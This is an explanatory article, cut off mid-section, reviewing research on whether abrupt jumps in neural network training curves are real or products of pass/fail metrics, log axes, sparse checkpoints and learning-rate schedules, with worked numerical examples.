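# Whether Abrupt Changes in Neural Network Training Are Real or Hide Gradual Progress

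## What the dispute is about

An abrupt transition in neural network training is a change in a measured quantity, usually a test score, that happens within a small share of the training run. They occur in toy networks that learn arithmetic and in language models that learn grammar. Some researchers take them as signs that the network has reorganised itself. Others think the network was improving all along, and that the score, the graph or the averaging hid the improvement. The disagreement matters in practice. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues point out that if a network can learn a skill in a small share of the run, tests on a half-trained network give little assurance about the finished one.

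Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained small networks on a puzzle known as sparse parity. Each input is a string of, say, 50 bits, and the right answer depends only on whether the bits at three particular positions contain an odd or an even number of ones. A network has to find the three positions from examples. For most of the run, its accuracy stays at about 50%, the same as blind guessing, and then it climbs to nearly 100% over a comparatively short stretch. Nothing in the earlier accuracy suggests that the climb is coming.

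### Reading a training curve

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them little by little. At each training step the computer runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a single number that is large when the outputs are far from the right answers. It then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly that way. Barak and colleagues write the rule in this form, where θ stands for the whole list of weights and t for the step:

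θ(t+1) = (1 − λ) θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. The learning rate η sets how far the weights move, and λ is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

For each input, the network gives every possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, so even a small gain in that probability lowers the loss. This makes the loss a continuous metric. Accuracy is a thresholded metric because it counts the network's output as correct only if the right answer has the highest logit. The margin is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers, so the output becomes correct when the margin rises above zero.

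Researchers train a network on one set of examples, the training data, and hold back others as test data, because a network can memorise what it trains on. Test accuracy sometimes rises sharply long after the network has fitted its training data, a pattern called grokking. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and plot each checkpoint's score against the number of steps. A stretch of this curve where the score hardly changes is called a plateau.

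### Who holds which view

There are two main arguments for gradual progress. Barak and colleagues, and later Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that training steadily builds the solution in the weights, but the usual scores don't reflect it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes the jump to the scoring rule, since a pass/fail score can make steady improvement look sudden.

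On the other side, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports that a language model formed an internal structure for grammar within a brief window of training, and that the jump still appeared when measured with continuous metrics. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) goes further and argues that abrupt changes happen throughout training, but that the usual loss curve hides most of them because it averages over all the data.

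These positions conflict less than they seem to. Barak and colleagues themselves call the jump in accuracy a phase transition. Gradual progress beneath a score that jumps is also compatible with quick changes beneath a smooth one, because the two claims concern different quantities and mostly different tasks. The remaining disagreement is about how common each case is and how to classify the jumps that people report. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues say that the choice of metric explains some of these jumps but not all, and they list as an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect changes in the network's mechanisms.

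### How fast, and which quantity

The jumps are not literally discontinuous, though papers in this field often describe them that way. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, for example, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) using the Adam update rule with a learning rate of 0.0001, so a typical step moved each weight by about 0.0001 or less. Logits and loss depend continuously on the weights, so they also change a little at a time, even in the middle of a jump. Too large a learning rate can make the loss change a lot in a single step, but the jumps in dispute take many steps.

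Barak and colleagues proved a theorem showing that an error curve can look sudden even when training has no discontinuity. They analysed an idealised network whose weights move smoothly instead of in separate steps. Its error still stays at 49% or above for nearly all of the time the network needs to solve the puzzle, and that share of the time approaches 100% as the inputs get longer. Showing that training was continuous therefore doesn't settle the dispute, which is about how fast a quantity changes and which quantity people have in mind.

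One measure of speed is the transition width, the number of training steps a quantity takes to go from 10% to 90% of its total rise. If accuracy on a two-choice task rises from 50% to 100%, the transition width is measured from 55% to 95% accuracy. If accuracy reaches those levels at steps 61,000 and 64,000 of a 100,000-step run, the transition width is 3,000 steps, or 3% of the run. Most people would call that abrupt, though no fixed cut-off separates abrupt from gradual.

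The width of a change depends on which quantity is measured, and it can vary widely within one run. For a test question with two possible answers, the probability of the right one is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. If m climbs at constant speed from −10 to +10 over 100,000 steps, the probability passes 10% at m ≈ −2.2 and 90% at m ≈ +2.2.

| Quantity | 10% of its rise | 90% of its rise | Transition width |
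|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | step 10,000 | step 90,000 | 80,000 steps |
| Probability of the right answer | about step 39,000 | about step 61,000 | about 22,000 steps |
| Right-or-wrong score | step 50,000 | step 50,000 | a single step |

All three rows are for the same weights and the same question. Accuracy over a thousand questions is an average of a thousand such flips, so the width of its transition depends on how close together the flips occur.

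Chen and colleagues, like Kangaslahti and colleagues, date a breakthrough to the step t at which [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)] is largest, where f is the measured quantity and Δ is a fixed number of steps. This is the point where the curve bends upwards most sharply. Even a very gentle S-shaped curve has such a point, so the formula dates a change but doesn't measure its width, or how long it took.

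### Three things that "real" can mean

Someone who calls a jump real may be making any of these claims:

- The useful behaviour changed quickly, meaning that a score somebody cares about has a short transition width.
- An internal structure formed quickly. Some identifiable part of the network, such as a circuit (a set of components that together carry out one computation), went from absent to working in a small share of the run.
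- The system underwent a phase transition in the physicist's sense, as water does when it freezes.

A network's behaviour can change quickly even when the structure behind it forms gradually. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is clock arithmetic with 113 hours, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Accuracy on the remaining sums stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data and then rose to nearly 100%. The mechanism that does the addition had been growing gradually inside the network since well before the rise.

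A network's internal structure can also change before its behaviour does. Chen and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and found that its loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000, about 3% of the 300,000 steps they analysed. Early in the drop, parts of the network quickly came to track which words depend on which in a sentence. The score on a grammar test also rose quickly, but only after this structure was in place.

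Even a smooth overall score may hide quick changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues split the loss by example and by the direction in which the weights moved. They found groups of examples whose loss shifted abruptly and together during stretches where the average curve looked flat. This is good evidence that something specific changed quickly, but further work is needed to show what structure, if any, appeared.

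*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the textbook position in physics that the properties of a finite system vary smoothly with temperature, and that true discontinuities can arise only in the limit of infinite size. Every neural network is finite, so a steep training curve alone cannot establish a phase transition. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) looks for further evidence, including whether the change gets sharper or more stable under controlled changes in data, network width or computing power.

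*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) presents a theory in which the transition is sharp only in the limit of infinite network size and softer in any finite network, so a small network's curve can look gradual even if the network belongs to a family with a genuine phase transition. In that theory, the transition is driven by the amount of training data, so the result does not necessarily describe a curve over training time.

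The literature uses "phase transition" loosely. Chen and colleagues treat it as a synonym for "breakthrough", "break" and "emergence", all meaning any sudden change in a brief window of training. Barez and colleagues apply it to qualitative shifts in general, without assuming that they are discontinuous. A paper with "phase transition" in its title may therefore be making only the claim about behaviour.

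### One training run or many models

Much of the evidence in this debate compares models of different sizes, rather than one model at different points in its training. The phrase "emergent abilities", which set off much of the argument, originally meant abilities that small models lack and large models have. Schaeffer and colleagues used that definition, and their arithmetic experiment compared four finished models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights. The horizontal axis of such a graph is model size, and each point is a separately trained network.

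A researcher who suspects that something happened between two checkpoints of a training run can repeat the run and save more checkpoints to examine. To see what happens between models with 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, a 26-fold gap, someone has to train models of intermediate size.

Chance can also produce a jump, because training starts from random numbers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes networks trained on addition whose results fall into separate clusters depending on that random start, even under a continuous metric. If a small model lands in the bad cluster and a larger one in the good cluster, the graph shows a jump that might not appear in a second pair of runs.

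Part of the argument about model size also applies to training time, because a pass/fail score makes a smooth improvement look more abrupt whether it comes from more weights or more training steps. The experimental findings do not carry over. Smooth improvement across four GPT-3 models under a suitable metric is not evidence that a circuit in another network formed slowly, and a quick change in BERT's internals does not count against what Schaeffer and colleagues found about benchmark scores across model sizes.

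Reviews nonetheless contrast results measured on different axes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the conclusion of Schaeffer and colleagues with that of *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). The 2024 paper used intermediate checkpoints and found that scores on two exam-style benchmarks start to improve only once the model's loss on its general training text falls below a threshold. This tipping point remained under continuous metrics. But the paper plots scores against loss, so a sharp change on its plots could be fast or slow in training steps, depending on how quickly the loss was falling at the time. The 2025 survey also describes an analysis of two leaderboard snapshots, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. That result concerns differences between models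 rather than changes within a single training run.

### The order of the checks

When the curve from a single run shows an abrupt change, it makes sense to start with the explanations that are easiest to test. Replacing a pass/fail score with a continuous one requires only the outputs of existing checkpoints. The next things to check are the time axis, the spacing of the checkpoints and the learning rate. The last step is to break the average curve down into separate examples and skills.

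The next step is to look inside the network to see whether anything grew during the plateau, and whether the internal changes came before, with or after the change in the score. Timing alone does not establish cause, so the checks after these use new training runs in which the experimenter suppresses or promotes the suspected structure, or takes a circuit apart to see which piece delays the rest. The test for a phase transition comes after these because it needs many runs at different sizes. The final question, which is worth asking only after that test, is whether the hidden progress could have been used to predict the jump.

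## Replace pass/fail scores with continuous ones

Language models write an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single character. The usual score is exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. The first check is to rescore existing checkpoints with a continuous metric.

### How a threshold sharpens a curve

Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For a ten-token answer, let p rise evenly from 0.5 to 1 over 100,000 training steps:

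| Training step | p | Exact match (p^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 40,000 | 0.70 | 2.8% |
| about 59,000 | 0.79 | 10% |
| about 87,000 | 0.93 | 50% |
| about 98,000 | 0.99 | 90% |

The model improves at a constant rate, yet exact match stays below 3% for the first 40,000 steps. The transition width for exact match is about 39,000 steps, compared with 80,000 for p. The curve clearly bends, but few people would call a change that takes 39% of the run abrupt. Longer answers make the curve sharper. With L = 100, the transition width shrinks to about 4,300 steps, all at the end of the run.

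Exact match can rise at most L times as fast as p, because the slope of p^L is L × p^(L−1) times the slope of p, and p^(L−1) is never more than 1. The same limit holds without assuming independence, as long as no other answers get worse. An answer that goes from wrong to fully right must gain at least one correct token out of L, so each percentage point gained in exact match requires a gain of at least 1/L of a point in the share of correct tokens.

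If answers have five tokens and exact match rises from 10% to 90% within 1,000 steps, the share of correct tokens must rise by at least 8 points over those steps. If errors are independent, it rises from 63% to 98%. In that case the token-level score also jumps, so the exact-match rule alone can't explain the jump.

A more demanding test is to measure p at every checkpoint, raise it to the power L and compare the result with the exact-match curve. Mistakes tend to cluster in the hard questions, which puts the measured exact match above p^L. But if the scoring rule made the exact-match curve steep, the two curves should have similar shapes.

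### Questions with a single-token answer

On a multiple-choice question the model only has to produce one letter, so L is 1, p^L equals p, and the argument above does not explain a sudden rise in accuracy. Accuracy can still rise faster than the network improves if the margins on many questions cross zero at about the same time.

Suppose the margins on a test form a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the curve moves upwards at constant speed. Accuracy goes from 10% to 90% while the average margin rises by 2.56σ. If the average margin climbs from −10 to +10 over 100,000 steps, the transition width is about 38,000 steps on a varied test (σ = 3) and about 6,400 steps on a uniform test (σ = 0.5), although the network is learning at the same speed in both cases.

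This effect has no limit like the factor of L. As the questions become more alike, the transition width shrinks towards a single step, so the steepness of an accuracy curve alone cannot rule out this explanation. It is most plausible for synthetic tasks, where a computer generates thousands of questions of one kind. A histogram of the margins at a checkpoint just before the jump will show whether most margins were close to zero and moving together.

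The same caution applies to the share of correct tokens in a long answer if the model always outputs its most likely token. Each token is then a pass/fail test, so the share can jump when the token margins cross zero at the same time.

### Test sets that are too small

A test with n questions cannot show success rates far below 1/n. In the ten-token example, the true rate of exact match at step 20,000 is 0.6%. The model will score zero on a 50-question test about 74% of the time, and it will then appear unable to do the task at all. On a 10,000-question test, it would get about 60 right. As a rule of thumb, a score of zero out of n is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3/n.

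Multiple-choice tests have a related problem, because early progress is hard to distinguish from lucky guesses. With four options, guessing gives an accuracy of 25% on average, and a test needs about 7,500 questions before a model with a true accuracy of 26% typically scores two standard errors above that.

Enlarging the test set is easy when a program can generate the questions. Scoring tokens instead of whole answers also helps, since 50 ten-token answers provide 500 tokens to score. A logarithmic vertical axis is also worth trying, because a rise from 0.1% to 2.8% looks flat on a linear axis even when the test measures it accurately.

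### The evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues

These arguments are best known for their use on GPT-3's arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, reported results on ten arithmetic tests. Scores jumped between the second-largest version, with 13 billion weights, and the largest, with 175 billion.

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that the probability of getting each token right improves smoothly with model size and that exact match turns that improvement into a jump. They had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, the jump appeared when the answer had four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. The jump disappeared, and performance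 improved smoothly with size.

Two further results fit the p^L account. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. Exact match also fell roughly geometrically as the answer got longer, as p^L implies, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. This is good evidence about these two tasks, though each smooth curve has only four points, one per model.

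They next examined BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. To search for jumps automatically, they used an existing "emergence score", which in essence is

(highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared changes between neighbouring model sizes)

The result is large when the overall change is much greater than the typical change from one model size to the next. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any possible jumps. In a separate list that a researcher annotated by hand, more than 92% of the jumps appeared under two metrics, exact match and a right-or-wrong multiple-choice grade.

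The 92% figure is suggestive, but interpreting it requires knowing what share of all BIG-Bench curves use those two metrics. If most do, most of the jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Comparing metrics on the same tasks is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA, a family of Google models whose outputs were available. They took tasks that showed a jump under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, a continuous measure of the error in the predicted probabilities. Those jumps also disappeared, although other researchers dispute how to read the result.

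Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any:

- They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, the curve showed a sharp rise.
- They trained transformers to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with size, but a score that required every character in a sequence to be right showed a jump.
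- They repeated the second trick with an older type of image network and handwritten digits, requiring up to five digits to be right at once. The effect was strongest when they plotted only a few model sizes.

These demonstrations prove that the choice of metric can produce an apparent jump. They don't show how many reported jumps have this cause, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they don't rule out emergent abilities in language models.

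All this evidence compares models of different sizes. For those comparisons, Schaeffer and colleagues could support the assumption that p changes smoothly by pointing to scaling laws, the observation that loss falls in a regular way as models grow. The p^L formula also holds for checkpoints from a single training run, but p itself may jump during the run, so a researcher has to measure it at each checkpoint.

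### Choosing a continuous metric

There is no neutral replacement for a pass/fail score. Each of the usual candidates can mislead in its own way:

- The probability of the right answer is easy to interpret, but it hardly moves while the right answer is far behind its competitors. It can also rise for an irrelevant reason. A model that discovers that the answer is always A, B, C or D will raise the right letter from almost zero to about 25% without learning anything about the questions.
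- The log-probability registers changes that are invisible in the probability, such as a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand. A change like that may make no practical difference. A few questions with extremely low probabilities can also dominate the average.
- The margin is the quantity that the threshold acts on, but it grows when the network scales up all its logits, even if the ranking of the answers stays the same. The strongest wrong answer may also change from one checkpoint to the next, which puts a kink in the curve.
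- Edit distance needs only the model's text, which is useful when the probabilities are not available. It measures matching digits rather than arithmetic. If the right answer is 2000, then 1999 is wrong in all four places and 9000 in only one. Each token is also still either right or wrong, so edit distance is not strictly continuous.
- The probability relative to a wrong alternative, p(right) / [p(right) + p(wrong)], removes gains that the two answers share, such as learning the format. It suits grammar tests, where a correct sentence can be paired with a nearly identical incorrect one. The result depends on the chosen alternative, since a model may prefer the right answer to that one and still rank a third answer higher.

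The choice matters because a model can assign more probability to the right answer without getting closer to choosing it. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed scores on individual questions through each step of the accuracy calculation, for five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They plotted these scores against training compute, estimated as 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens. This axis mixes model size with training time because they included intermediate checkpoints.

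Multiple-choice accuracy is calculated from the log-probability of the right answer among everything the model could write. Exponentiating gives the probability, and dividing that by the total probability of the listed options gives the right answer's share among them. Accuracy depends only on whether that share is the largest. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the correlation between compute and log-probability was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The correlation between compute and the right answer's share was above 0.75 for only about 40%, and the relationship between compute and accuracy was weaker still.

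Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues trace the loss of predictability to the probability that models place on the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, since each wrong option then gets 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option. Across questions with the same probability for the right answer, the probability on wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over questions doesn't cancel out these differences, because accuracy is not a linear function of the probabilities.

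A smooth log-probability curve shows that the right answer was becoming more likely, but this doesn't establish that the model was getting better at telling the right answer from the wrong ones, though people often infer that it was. A multiple-choice test is meant to measure that ability, and tracking it requires the margin, or the probability relative to each wrong option.

The Brier score has a similar weakness. It adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al.) compares two models that ignore the question. On a four-option test whose right answers are spread evenly, a model that always answers A with full confidence gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that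 gives every option 25% gets 0.75. A network that gradually moved from the first behavior to the second would show a large, smooth improvement without getting any better at identifying the right answers.

They apply this to the LaMDA result. If the published scores were divided by the number of options, as they assume, guessing would score 0.25 on tasks with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five. By their reading of the graphs, only the largest model did better than that. The smooth curve would then mostly show small models improving from worse than guessing towards the guessing level, with real ability appearing only at the end. This depends on their assumption about the normalisation, but a simple remedy either way is to draw the guessing level on the graph, whichever metric it uses. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the more general point that the dispute depends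 both on whether the metric is continuous and on how people compare scores with a baseline for the task.

### Jumps that survive continuous scoring

Researchers have several times replaced a pass/fail score and still found a jump. In an early attempt, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which popularized the term "emergent abilities", rescored three BIG-Bench text-writing tasks with metrics that give partial credit. These included BLEURT, as well as BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlaps with a reference text. The jump across model sizes appeared under all the metrics.

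A metric that gives partial credit can still change abruptly. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and one version of ROUGE changed sharply when the error rate per token changed only slightly. BLEU multiplies the scores for matching sequences of one, two, three and four words, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Even a perfect three-word answer gets zero, because it contains no four-word sequence. Schaeffer and colleagues did not simulate BLEURT, so the 2022 result is still some evidence, but weaker than it first appears.

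Du and colleagues' study is more useful for judging a training run because it follows checkpoints. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of their twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two sets of math word problems), scores were no better than guessing until the loss on general training text fell to about 2.2.

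On the exam questions, the tipping point also appeared in the probability of the right answer and in the Brier score. The Brier score improved earlier, but only while it was still worse than the 0.75 that a guesser would get. This is good evidence that right-or-wrong scoring alone did not cause the plateau.

It is much weaker evidence of an abrupt rise. The paper describes performance as climbing gradually after the tipping point, as the loss falls. A curve that is flat and then slopes upwards has a corner, but its transition width can still be large.

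Small transformers provide clearer cases. Gopalani and Hu studied training runs in which the loss stays on a plateau and then drops abruptly. The loss is continuous, so a pass/fail rule can't have caused the drop. They found the same pattern in networks with one to six layers and with different numbers of attention heads and internal widths. It also appeared when they replaced the Adam update rule with plain gradient descent on random batches, so it isn't specific to one optimiser. BERT's loss also drops abruptly, and its results on the grammar tests still jump when scored continuously. These cases pass the first check, so something other than pass/fail scoring must explain the abrupt changes.

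Hong and Hong (2025) give a more doubtful example in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and repeated the run with five random seeds. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters, split them into words and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. The average length of the correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters around steps 230 to 250 of 600. The number of different incorrect words peaked at about the same time and then collapsed.

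Hong and Hong also counted correct words in successive windows of 21 words and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 if correct words occur at random and lower if they are evenly spaced. It settled below 1 after the transition. Hong and Hong present these measures as continuous and offer them as an answer to Schaeffer and colleagues. They report that the ordinary loss curves show no sign of the transition.

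But all their measures start from a list that classifies each word as right or wrong. "You" counts as right only when all three letters are correct, which is the p^L situation with L = 3. By default, they also generate text by always taking the most likely character. This adds another threshold, because a tiny change in probability can switch the output from one letter to another. Agreement between measures is also weaker evidence when they all come from the same labelled text.

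When the transition happened and how long it took are also uncertain. The number of different correct words grew fastest from about step 250 to step 400, which is a quarter of the run. The text certainly changed, and the five seeds make it unlikely that the pattern was a fluke of one run. But the loss was smooth, so a gradual change in the character probabilities could still explain the pattern. Plotting the probability that the network gives to "u" after "yo" at every checkpoint could test this.

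### When pass/fail is what matters

Some people accept the p^L argument but say it misses the point, because users often need the whole answer to be right. For example, one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* did not rescore two tasks, unscrambling words and copying text according to instructions, on the grounds that exact match is the only sensible score for them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, the 2025 survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass/fail metric but improves continuously under a finer one.

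Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and write that they know of no studies on whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind. If a company can use a system only when 90% of its answers are fully correct, then the step at which exact match passes 90% is a real event for that company, regardless of how p changed.

The reply supports the claim that useful behaviour changed quickly, but not the claim that something inside the network formed quickly. When p rises smoothly and p^L reproduces the exact-match curve, we can explain the steep part of the curve without a sudden internal change, however much the curve matters to users.

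Another objection, which the computer scientist Tianshi Li made to Quanta Magazine, is that the 2023 paper doesn't explain which metrics will jump or when. Wei writes in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that these abilities are interesting partly because they are hard to predict by extending the curves of smaller models. Finding a smooth quantity beneath a jump afterwards doesn't mean that the jump could have been forecast from it.

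### Rescaling can also create a jump

The smoothest available metric isn't necessarily the true one. Any curve that rises throughout a run, however steeply, can be turned into a straight line by stretching the vertical axis in the right way, and a different stretch can turn a straight line into a near-step. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher can choose a metric that creates a jump or one that removes it.

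Taking logarithms can create a jump or remove one. As an example of removal, suppose the probability of the right answer starts at one in a million and grows tenfold every 10,000 steps, reaching 1 at step 60,000. The log-probability rises in a straight line, so its transition width, the time it takes to go from 10% to 90% of its total rise, is 48,000 steps. The probability itself stays below 10% until step 50,000 and passes 90% about 9,500 steps later.

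If the probability instead rises linearly from one in a million to 1 over 100,000 steps, the log-probability makes half of its total rise in the first 100 steps, when the model is still wrong about 999 times out of 1,000. Someone who plotted only the log-probability would report an abrupt improvement at the start of training.

Showing that a change looks gradual or abrupt under one metric therefore proves little. The result is stronger evidence if the researcher chose the metric before seeing the curves and if its units mean something for the task. BIG-Bench has about 40 metrics, more than 200 tasks and about ten model families, so a search through all the combinations will turn up some jumps by chance.

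A quantity that is constant during a plateau stays constant under every rescaling, so taking the logarithm or square of a margin that stays flat on a large test set cannot reveal gradual progress. Only a different quantity could. A rescaling that preserves order also cannot change which of two checkpoints scored higher on a given question. The pass/fail rule accounts for a jump in accuracy if the margin on each question rises steadily through the plateau and many margins cross zero together, but not if the margins stay flat and then rise abruptly.

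## Check the time axis, the checkpoints and the learning rate

A jump that still appears with a continuous score may look abrupt only because the graph compresses the part of training where the change happened, or because the checkpoints are too far apart to show how long it took. The learning rate may also have changed partway through the run, which can make the loss fall steeply without any reorganisation of the network. Checking the axis and the checkpoint spacing takes minutes, but checking the learning rate may require new training runs.

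### Logarithmic time axes

Equal distances on a linear axis stand for equal numbers of steps. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal ratios, so the stretch from step 10 to step 100 gets as much room as the stretch from step 10,000 to step 100,000. The share of a log axis that a change fills is

log₁₀(last step ÷ first step) ÷ (number of powers of ten on the axis)

Suppose a score goes from 10% to 90% of its total increase between steps 28,000 and 72,000 of a 100,000-step run. This interval fills 44% of a linear axis, but only about 8% of a log axis that runs from step 1 to step 100,000.

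| Change | Share of linear axis | Share of log axis |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 28,000 to 72,000 | 44% | 8% |
| Steps 10,000 to 90,000 | 80% | 19% |
| Steps 61,000 to 64,000 | 3% | 0.4% |
| Steps 100 to 1,000 | 0.9% | 20% |

A score that improves at a constant rate over a 100,000-step run has made only 10% of its gain by step 10,000. A log axis that starts at step 1 puts that step four-fifths of the way across. The curve therefore stays low for most of the width and then rises steeply, so steady learning looks like a late breakthrough. The log axis also stretches out the start of training, so a change that took less than 1% of the run can look gradual.

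Critics of the original grokking plots say that the log axis makes the change look more dramatic. This criticism applies more to the steepness of the rise than to the delay before it. If the network in the example had fitted its training data by step 1,000, the delay until step 28,000 would fill 27% of the linear axis and 29% of the log axis. The rise is less than a fifth as wide on the log axis as on the linear one.

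Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) similarly criticizes charts that plot test scores against the logarithm of the computing power a model uses to answer. A straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress, although each further gain requires several times as much computing power as the last.

A log axis is the right choice for comparing times that differ by large factors. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a power law to the time that networks take to grok across 356 training runs. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and this one accounts for about 73% of the variance in the logarithm of the grokking time. But each point on that plot is a whole run, so the plot doesn't show how fast accuracy rose within any of them. The paper also fits a survival model to the same times and infers that a network accelerates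 once its transition begins. The model doesn't support this inference, because it describes how the chance of grokking changes during a run, and a run with a growing chance of grokking could still grok slowly.

A log axis makes sense for a single run if events at step 100 and step 100,000 both matter. A linear plot of the same curve is then worth adding, along with the transition width in steps, which is 44,000 in the example on either axis.

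### Checkpoint spacing and smoothing

If a score is near its minimum at step 60,000 and near its maximum at step 70,000, with no checkpoint in between, the transition could have taken anywhere from one step to nearly 10,000, and the graph would show a single leap in every case. Du and colleagues' checkpoints, for example, were far enough apart that a change taking less than about 1.4% of their longest runs could fall entirely between two of them.

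To guarantee five checkpoints inside a transition, a researcher has to space them at most a fifth of its width apart. A 3,000-step transition needs a checkpoint every 600 steps, or about 167 over a 100,000-step run. Since the width isn't known in advance, it is more efficient to train in two passes. The researcher first trains with coarse spacing, then returns to the last checkpoint before the jump and repeats only the steps around it, saving every 500 steps. Repeating steps 60,000 to 70,000 adds 20 checkpoints and takes a tenth of the compute of the original run.

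The repeat has to follow the original path, which requires restoring the weights, the order of the training data, the state of the random number generator and the state of the optimiser, such as Adam's running averages of past gradients. If any of these are missing, the jump may move or change shape.

Some projects save checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which covers early training well but leaves large gaps later. In the example above, only steps 32,768 and 65,536 would fall inside the 44,000-step rise.

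Smoothing does the opposite and makes fast changes look gradual. A moving average over w steps turns an instantaneous jump into a ramp w steps long, with a transition width of 0.8w. Many plotting tools use exponential smoothing, where each plotted value is, say, 99% of the previous plotted value plus 1% of the new measurement. This spreads an instantaneous jump over about 220 steps, or about 2,200 if the weight on the previous value is 99.9%.

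How much detail smoothing hides depends on the length of the run. In *MiniLingua*, Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues (2025) smoothed a language model's loss curve over 100 steps, which is harmless in a run of 715,000 steps. The same window would hide most of the detail in a 600-step run like that of Hong and Hong. Plotting the raw measurements behind the smoothed line shows what the smoothing has hidden. Averaging over examples that change at different times also blurs a curve, and adding checkpoints doesn't undo that.

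A researcher can also fit a standard curve to the points. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) fits an S-shaped function, the error function, to accuracy curves and measures their steepness near the midpoint. This gives a consistent number for comparing runs. But with only one or two checkpoints inside the rise, the measured steepness depends heavily on the choice of function.

### Why the loss drops when the learning rate falls

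Many developers of language models now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The learning rate climbs from near zero during a short warmup, stays constant for most of the run, and then falls to zero or close to it, often over the last 10% to 20% of the steps. The older cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually after the warmup. With warmup-stable-decay, the loss falls slowly during the stable phase and then drops sharply when the decay, or cooldown, begins.

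Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, saw this drop in both the training loss and the loss on held-back text, closely aligned with the fall in the learning rate. Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, found the same shape in both a language model with 160 million weights and an image classifier with 334,000. These drops pass the previous check because the loss is a continuous metric, but their timing depends on when the experimenter cuts the learning rate.

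Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain the drop by treating the loss as a landscape. Each setting of the weights is a location, and the loss is its height. They suppose that the landscape resembles a river valley, with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downhill. Their simplest example has only two weights:

L(x, y) = γx²/2 − y

Changing x away from zero climbs one side of the valley, and γ sets how steep the sides are. Increasing y moves downstream and lowers the loss. Training with a constant learning rate η then goes as follows:

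1. Each step moves the weights downstream by a distance proportional to η, so a high learning rate makes fast progress along the valley.
2. Each batch is a random sample of the data, so the gradient contains noise, which throws the weights up one side of the valley or the other.
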